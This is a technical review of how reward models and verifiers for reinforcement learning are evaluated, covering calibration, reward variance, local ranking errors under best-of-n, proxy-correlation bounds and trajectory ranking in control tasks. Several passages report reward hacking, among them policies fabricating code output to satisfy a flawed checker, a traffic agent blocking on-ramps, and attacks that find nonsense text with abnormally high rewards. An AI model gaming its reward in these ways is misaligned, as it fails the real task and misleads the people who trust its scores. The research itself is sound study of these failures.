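The best-known evidence that AUC and calibration matter comes from Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*. They trained verifiers to read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and estimate the probability that the fix worked. They tested the verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, with 32 attempts at each. Two early verifiers, each trained on about 20,000 examples, were almost equally good at picking an attempt but had very different effects in reinforcement learning:

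| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the top-scoring attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B's | |
| ECE | About a third of B's | |
| Result of reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |
| Successes to failures in training data | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Attempts in training data | From a mix of models | From another model only |
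| Issues in training data | From several datasets | From one dataset |

On eight randomly chosen issues, verifier A mostly gave successful attempts high scores and failed ones low scores, while verifier B's scores for the two groups overlapped. Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward for reinforcement learning needs good discrimination and calibration, as well as the ability to rank a good attempt first.

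The comparison doesn't show which of these properties caused the difference, because it covers only two verifiers, and they differ in AUC, ECE and three features of their training data. Poor ranking alone could explain the failure. Best-of-n uses only the top of each list, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so a tau computed within each issue might also have distinguished the two verifiers.

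The later experiments have the same limitation. The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 examples. Combining its score with unit tests raised the trained policy's success rate to 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for unit tests alone. A policy trained with a third verifier, described as "poorly calibrated", scored 10% to 21% on four other test suites, compared with 19% to 33% for a policy trained with SWE-RM's score alone. But the third verifier was trained on only 5,000 examples and had a lower AUC.

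Shum and colleagues trained five verifiers on the same amount of data with different ratios of successes to failures. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, ECE ranged from 0.121 to 0.541, while AUC stayed between 0.734 and 0.755 and the best-of-32 success rate between 69.4% and 71.8%. Reinforcement learning with each of the five verifiers would have been a better test of the effect of calibration, because it would have varied calibration almost by itself, but Shum and colleagues report no such runs.

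Much of that calibration error probably comes from a mismatch in base rates. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67% of the issues. The ratio with the lowest ECE, two successes per failure, is also 67% successes, while the ratio with the highest ECE, one success per eight failures, is 11% successes. A policy's success rate changes as it learns, so a verifier that is well calibrated at the start of a run may not stay well calibrated.

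The comparison between verifiers also suggests that pooled AUC is a poor guide to how well a verifier chooses among attempts at the same issue. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an older verifier, SWE-Gym, had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But picking the attempt SWE-Gym scored highest gave a success rate of 51.2%, slightly below the model's ordinary rate of 51.6%, while picking with SWE-RM gave 62.0%. SWE-Gym can only read much shorter records, so it may have been unable to score many of the attempts, which could explain part of the difference.

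### Does calibration make the training signal right?

A calibrated score need not give the same average policy update as the true outcomes would, although *SWE-RM* argues in an appendix that it does. If a policy succeeds 67% of the time and every attempt scores 0.67, the verifier is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is zero because all attempts get the same reward. Calibration requires only that scores match the success rate among attempts with the same score, whereas the update from true outcomes depends on which of those attempts succeeded.

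Halving every score of a calibrated verifier makes it miscalibrated but cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter of its original value. This contradicts the appendix, which also states that miscalibration always makes the updates at least as noisy as calibrated scores would.

Average error rates can also be a poor guide to what training will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy improved but levelled off early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output instead of calculating, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Collapse was possible even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start. An AUC or ECE measured before training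 also averages over error patterns, so verifier B's lower AUC and higher ECE might not have caused its collapse.

### When ECE improves for the wrong reason

Worse training data can improve calibration. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback after randomly flipping some of the preference labels. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model based on Llama-2-7B-Chat kept about 94% of its best accuracy.

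The flipped labels pull every prediction towards 50%. If p is the true probability that people prefer a response and f is the share of flipped labels, the probability in the training data is

p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

When f is 30%, a true preference of 95% appears as 68%. A model can still learn the right order from such data, but with less confidence. The original reward model was evidently overconfident, and the noise happened to correct this. The same noise would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident.

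Unfamiliar text can have a similar effect. In an early study of the question, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on summaries in English and in machine translations into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
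| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts, which is worrying for reinforcement learning because training changes the responses. With translated prompts and English responses, accuracy fell slightly but ECE improved.

LeVine and colleagues then replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. With light corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy corruption, confidence also fell to match the low accuracy, and ECE became better than on clean text. They acknowledge that the original human preferences may not apply to heavily garbled text, so the result for light corruption is more informative. It suggests that overconfidence may be worst when responses have moved moderately far from the training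 data.

### Calibration and accuracy across reward models

More accurate reward models are usually better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Malik and colleagues compared with best-of-n and PPO results. Thies and colleagues used the Plackett-Luce formula to convert the scores of four responses into the probability that each was the best. Expected calibration error (ECE) correlated strongly but imperfectly with the benchmark score. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence follows correctness less closely in mathematics because a small slip can make an entire answer wrong. They leave the effect of calibration on policy training to future work.

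This kind of calibration concerns only the best response. Thies and colleagues prove that neither it nor the calibration of pairwise preferences guarantees the other. Multiplying a model's rewards by a constant can change its ECE a great deal without changing its accuracy, so part of the variation between models may reflect arbitrary differences in scale.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together. Its best 32-billion-parameter model reached 90.9% accuracy on RewardBench with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.2%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the baseline. The paper calculates ECE on three quality grades (bad, normal and good), so these values aren't comparable with ECE calculated on pairs.

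A reward model can also have a low ECE even if it is poor at telling better responses from worse ones. *RewardUQ* (2026) found ECE below 0.1 for reward models based on both Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. But the smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, so much of its good calibration came from rarely making confident predictions.

### Reward variance

Even a reward that orders every pair correctly can be a poor training signal if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses.

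Policy optimisation shifts probability according to how far each response's reward is above or below the average. If the likely responses all score about the same, the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/(reward variance)^(1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate reward scores one very good response far above all others.

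They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model as the gold standard. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth kept the gold reward's order exactly but compressed the gaps. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
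|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly ordered reward with compressed gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward did. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and could decline.

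Across the six proxies, the gain in gold score after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative value depends on the artificial sixth reward. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but not that variance is the better guide when choosing between ordinary reward models. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

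High variance doesn't help if the reward is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the gold score didn't rise to match.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant increases their variance, but in preliminary experiments it didn't change the pattern of results. Razin and colleagues explain that when the true signal is weak, multiplying the rewards also amplifies the sampling noise. It matters more whether the reward separates the responses that a particular policy is likely to write. The same reward can do this well for one policy and badly for another, which may partly explain why RewardBench 2 scores didn't predict PPO results. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it.

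### What each measure needs, detects and misses

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between reward and gold preferences | A gold order, or gold preferences on pairs | Wrong order anywhere in the list | Size of gaps, overconfidence |
| Reward accuracy | Gold preferences on pairs | Wrong order on those pairs | The same as tau |
| AUC | Correct or incorrect labels | Incorrect responses scored above correct ones | Overconfidence; if pooled, failure to separate responses to the same prompt |
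| ECE | Predicted probabilities and outcomes | Overconfidence and underconfidence | Whether the predictions distinguish good responses from bad ones |
| Brier score | Predicted probabilities and outcomes | Poor calibration and poor discrimination combined | Which of the two is at fault |
| Reward variance | Scores on the policy's own responses, on a common scale | Scores too close together for fast training | Whether the reward is right |

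## How can a high average correlation hide a serious local error?

An average correlation gives every pair of responses equal weight, but optimisation favours the responses with the highest proxy rewards. If the proxy reward is wrong only for those responses, or only for one kind of prompt, the average correlation can be high even when training on that reward produces a bad policy.

### One bad response at the top

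Suppose a proxy ranks 100 responses to a prompt correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. This misorders 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Pairwise agreement is 98%, tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.94, even though the response with the highest proxy reward is the worst of the 100.

Best-of-n soon finds it. If we sample uniformly with replacement, the worst response wins whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With gold scores from 1 for the worst response to 100 for the best, the results are:

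| Samples (n) | Chance of returning the worst response | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 83 |
| 16 | 15% | 81 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 |

With 70 or more samples, it would be better to pick a response at random.

Suppose instead that the proxy puts the *best* response last and ranks the rest correctly. Tau, rho and pairwise agreement are the same as before, but best-of-n picks a response only about one place below the best.

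In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) plot the average gold score at each percentile of the proxy reward and prove that more samples can make best-of-n worse only if this curve falls somewhere. They also prove that an error confined to the top fraction δ of responses changes the average result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the gold score's range. An error in the top 1% therefore has little effect at n = 2 but can dominate the result at n = 200.

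The error need not be a single freak response. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers rewards that follow one bell curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

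n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

With a difference in means of 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 90 samples. The AUC is 0.80, and a reward with equal standard deviations could have the same AUC and never decline.

Such failures seem uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The four top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the coding test MBPP+. On that test, the program that the reward model Starling-7B scored highest of the 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one.

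When calculated separately for each combination, ordinary accuracy was almost as good as a statistic based on the top four responses at predicting where a limit on n would help (AUC 0.97 versus 0.98). So averaging over tasks was the greater danger in these data.

### One bad group of prompts

Suppose a reward has a tau of 0.8 on 95% of prompts and −1 on the other 5%. The average is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.71

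which means that the reward orders about 86% of pairs correctly. A reward with a tau of 0.71 on every prompt has the same average. The first reward, however, ranks every pair backwards on one prompt in twenty, and training on it would teach the policy to prefer the worst answers there. If those prompts are all questions about drug doses, the average gives no hint of it.

### Which errors affect training?

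Some ranking errors do no harm, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest model, training changes the score behind a response's probability at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A response therefore gains ground only if its reward is above the policy's average, and an unlikely response gains slowly. This leads to five kinds of error:

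| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong, but below the policy's average reward | Benign: the response doesn't attract probability |
| Wrong for a response the initial policy almost never writes | Benign: the response has a negligible influence |
| Too low for a mediocre response that is likelier than the best one | Beneficial: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |
| Higher for a bad response than for the best one | Harmful: the policy can move to the bad response |
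| Middling for a bad response that is likelier than the best one | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |

Surprisingly, an error in the proxy can also speed up training. In one of the paper's examples, the best response has a true reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is zero, so the mediocre response initially gains probability at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best one at 0.05. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stays there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

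Errors on rare responses are harmless only for a limited time. In the proof, the highest initial probability a misjudged response can have without causing harm shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Best-of-n lacks even this temporary protection. In the 100-response example, the misjudged response has a 1% chance of being sampled on each draw, and best-of-n returns it most of the time once n reaches 100.

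The same error can thus be harmless for one initial policy and harmful for another. *Harm-aware accuracy* tries to allow for this. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest reward of any rejected response < the larger of (reward of the preferred response, policy's average reward)

Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average reward of 2. If the preferred response scores 0.5 and the rejected one scores 1, ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response is below average and shouldn't gain probability. If the rejected response scores 3 instead, both measures count an error. Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient in the first case if the preferred response is outstanding, because a reward of 0.5 would steer the policy away from an answer it should learn.

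Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They estimated the policy's average reward from ten responses per prompt. The table gives the Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold score, calculated from their published results. It also shows the gains from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B:

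| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain with InternLM2-1.8B | Gains with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

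Harm-aware accuracy predicted the gains clearly better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models. It hardly helped for OLMo, and for Qwen it ranked the reward models exactly as ordinary accuracy did. That is probably because Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction training, so few of the rejected responses scored below its own. The highest correlation is just under 0.4, and with only 13 reward models, chance often produces values of 0.3. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts predicted the gains much worse, with negative correlations.

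The reward model InternLM2-1.8B shows how an average can hide a local error. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models. It was the best reward model for OLMo, but when it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B, a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's less than 1% of the time. Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on which policy is being trained, so it couldn't have predicted both outcomes. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it also ranked InternLM2-1.8B near the middle for the two policies that InternLM2-1.8B damaged.

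A reward that ranks responses correctly can still leave a policy stuck. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints and gave it half a point for each constraint it met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy learned only that one. Giving a point only when the policy met both constraints could teach it both, but in that setting about half of the runs learned neither.

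### When does correlation give a guarantee?

A correlation describes the sampled responses, which usually come from the base policy. Training then shifts the policy toward different responses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that a correlation still gives a guarantee if the policy doesn't move too far.

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its Pearson correlation with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour is r, where r is greater than zero. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator with average speed as the proxy. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained policy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while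 cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the correlation.

Their guarantee measures both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of (trained policy's probability / base policy's probability) over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. The guarantee rules out reward hacking when the proxy gain is at least √((1 − r²) × χ²). At r = 0.94, this threshold is 0.34 × √χ².

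Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

If the scores in the 100-response example are simply the ranks, the Pearson correlation equals rho, 0.94, and the bound works out as follows:

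| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 7 | at least 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Best of 100 | 45 | at least −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Always the top-scoring response | 99 | at least −1.7 | −1.7 |

The last row meets the bound exactly, so no other gold scores with the same mean, the same spread and a correlation of 0.94 would make that policy worse.

For long responses the guarantee is usually too weak to use, because small changes to each token multiply. Suppose training changes each of 200 tokens, with a χ² of 0.05 per token. The KL divergence of the whole response is about 5 nats, but its χ² is 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,000. At r = 0.94, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 45 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The developer also needs gold scores for the base policy's responses to estimate r, which must be a Pearson correlation rather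 than tau or rho.

A χ² penalty can still work in practice. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model with no penalty, its gold score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The researchers also used the gold score to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer without gold scores couldn't do.

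### Rare errors of enormous size

The usual KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but a gold score no better than the base policy's.

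Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.02 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is still at least 10 points and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the first change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. The χ² divergence of the first change is about a million, so a χ² penalty would prevent it.

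Ordinary samples wouldn't contain any of these responses, so they wouldn't affect a measured tau. Changing the size of the rewards without changing their order can also create the problem. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a proxy's rewards to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. Under penalties from the Rényi family, one of which is log(1 + χ²), it mostly rose and levelled off. But the researchers used the same coefficient for every penalty, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

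Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards that Starling-7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. They didn't search every sequence. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a later attack, TOMPA, that found nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards.

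Light-tailed error can still be unsafe if its size depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and the Pearson correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.52. However, nearly all the responses with extremely high proxy rewards are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so choosing them yields only average quality. Gui and colleagues simulated errors that were largest for the worst responses, and best-of-n eventually got worse even with a proxy that ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

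### Ways to find local errors

The simplest remedy is to report tau or accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, which would have revealed the coding failures. But someone has to think of the right groups in advance, and each group needs its own gold labels. If a fault affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it 37% of the time. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Among 100 groups with no fault, about five will look unusual at the 5% significance level.

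Top-weighted versions of tau give more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. Ma and colleagues weight each pair by 1/(i + j), where i and j are the positions of the two responses in one of the rankings. It matters a great deal which ranking supplies the positions, and how steep the weights are. These are the values for the 100-response example:

| Weight of a pair | Positions taken from | Weighted tau |
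|---|---|---|
| Equal | Either | 0.96 |
| 1/(i + j) | Gold ranking | 0.98 |
| 1/(i + j) | Proxy ranking | 0.89 |
| 1/i² + 1/j² | Proxy ranking | −0.23 |
| Only pairs that include the top response | Proxy ranking | −1 |

Weighting by position in the gold ranking makes the error *harder* to see, because the misplaced response is at the bottom of that ranking. A check on a reward should use positions from the proxy ranking instead.

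No principle determines how steeply the weights should fall with rank. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes the choice as arbitrary and uses weights of 1/rank² in its main experiments. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) rejects its steepest weights because they may be too sensitive to the first position. Steep weights also let a few pairs decide the result, which wastes labels and makes the result vary more from sample to sample. A simpler alternative, which Wen and colleagues included among their measures, is the gold rank of the response with the highest proxy reward, which is 100th out of 100 in the example. This measure gives only one number per prompt, so it needs many prompts.

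The lower quantiles of tau show how bad the worst prompts are without requiring developers to group the prompts. In the subgroup example, the worst 5% of prompts have an average tau of −1. But with only eight responses per prompt, some prompts will have a strongly negative tau by luck. Developers can check by sampling and labelling new responses to the lowest-scoring prompts. A real fault will show up again, but a low tau caused by luck usually won't.

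Checking the proxy rewards alone would take less work, but their distribution doesn't show whether the top responses are good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) recommends examining the upper tail, where rare extreme scores can dominate selection. But when Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on n would help, the AUC was only 0.36, worse than guessing.

People can also read individual responses. PACS can help choose which ones, but it misses shared mistakes, so reviewers should also read the top-scoring responses to a random sample of prompts. Reading responses is slow, and it depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad answer. A review also covers only the responses available at the time. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising best-of-n curve beyond the number of responses tested, because a fault in the top 0.1% may not appear until n is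 in the hundreds.

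## Can rankings of whole behaviours expose a bad reward in control tasks?

Ranking whole behaviours can expose a badly wrong reward before anyone trains on it, but it is much less reliable for choosing between reasonable-looking rewards. The evidence comes from control tasks such as driving, landing a spacecraft or moving a robot, where a policy chooses a series of actions instead of writing a response.

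### Why rank whole behaviours?

At each step of a control task, the policy observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. One complete run is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, so one point now is worth more than two points 100 steps later. At γ = 0.999, one point now is worth less than those two later points. Ranking behaviours by return therefore tests the reward and the discount factor together.

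Designers often write rewards for control tasks by hand. The simplest reward is given only for success, but a policy that rarely succeeds learns little from it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for things like progress and safety, whose relative sizes are hard to get right. The usual check is to train a policy and watch what it does, which is slow. But in a driving task, for example, someone who couldn't choose the right numbers can often still say which of two drives was better.

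*LEMUR* (2026), which concerns learning several objectives from preferences, warns that a reward can rank single states well but whole behaviours wrongly, so checking individual steps isn't enough.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well a person's ranking of trajectories agrees with a ranking of the same trajectories by return. It uses tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties.

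The 2025 paper gives a driving example:

| Behaviour | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of a safe drive, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the risky drive, the TAC would be 1, and the comparison would not show that the penalty for crashing is too small. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. The penalty would have to exceed 90 points to rank the risky drive below staying parked.

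Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the TAC, and neither does adding the same amount to every step. *Potential-based shaping*, a common way to speed up learning, also leaves the TAC unchanged if the trajectories all start in the same state. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. In the discounted sum, every potential cancels except the first, so the return changes by −Φ(first state). If two trajectories start in different states, some choice of Φ will reverse their order, so a check should compare trajectories with the same start.

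These proofs assume that the behaviour never ends. If episodes can end early, an extra point per step favours longer episodes, which can change both the ranking and the best policy.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid in which an agent looks for food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends without hunger. Participants saw a "domain expert's" ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between pairs of rewards. A choice counted as correct if that reward trained better policies. Each participant worked under three conditions:

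| Information | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The expert's ranking came from the task score, which also determined which reward was better. The study therefore shows that the TAC helps when the ranking is right, but it doesn't test rankings that contain human mistakes. The choices were also fairly easy, and the TAC mostly helped people avoid useless rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward produced policies that averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one.

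Ranking 54 rewards with 12 trajectories gave nearly the same order as ranking them with 1,200, with an average tau of 0.83 between the two orders. With 25 trajectories, the average tau was 0.93. The trajectories came from agents at different stages of training, because a set of similar trajectories can miss a fault that appears only in other situations.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gave the TAC a harder test in a racing game. The researchers had a language model write ten candidate rewards per round and used the TAC to discard half of them before training. They later checked whether the TAC predicted which of two trained agents an AI judge would prefer. It was clearly better than guessing only when calculated from about 100 preferences, but their runs had collected just ten per round for up to four rounds. They conclude that the filter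 probably hadn't helped much. Even this check favoured the TAC, because the preferences used to calculate it were among those it had to predict.

### Tuning a reward by hand

Designers usually have to find the weights themselves rather than choose between two finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the returns their weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the TAC.

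Policies trained on the TAC group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.04). The TAC group also reported a lower workload, 2.8 compared with 4.1. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments in the TAC group and 50 in the other.

The individual results, sorted by TAC, show how well it predicted success:

| TAC | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
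|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 17% | 60% | 100% | 99% |

The Spearman correlation is 0.65 across all 11 rewards but zero among the seven with a TAC of at least 0.62. As with the language reward models in RewardBench 2, low scores identified rewards that didn't work, but differences between the higher scores meant little.

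The rewards with TACs of 0.62 and 0.68 were similar. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing and subtracted 10 for a crash. The second also subtracted 0.1 points per step for each of two engines fired, and differed in some smaller ways. Firing both engines for 100 steps would lose 20 points, as much as the difference between landing and crashing. That could explain why the policy never landed on the pad, although the researchers didn't test this.

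### Training on the coefficient

The sequel also turns the TAC into an objective for training a reward model. The TAC itself can't serve directly, because a small change in the reward usually leaves every pair in the same order and so gives no direction for improvement. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count of pairs with a smooth function:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (return of first trajectory − return of second))

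Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When α is very large, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, and the average is the ordinary TAC without ties.

The standard alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward scores the behaviour a person rejected five points above the one they preferred. The gradient on that gap is still nearly at full strength with cross-entropy (0.99), but close to zero with Soft-TAC when α is 1 (0.0002). The small gradient is useful if the person's label was a mistake, but if the label was right, Soft-TAC makes almost no correction on a pair where the reward is badly wrong.

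Muslimani and colleagues prove that if at least one reward fits every preference, only rewards that fit every preference maximise Soft-TAC. They also prove that random labelling errors don't change the best reward, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Both proofs apply in the limit of large α, but the experiments used α = 1.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward |
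|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (a robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

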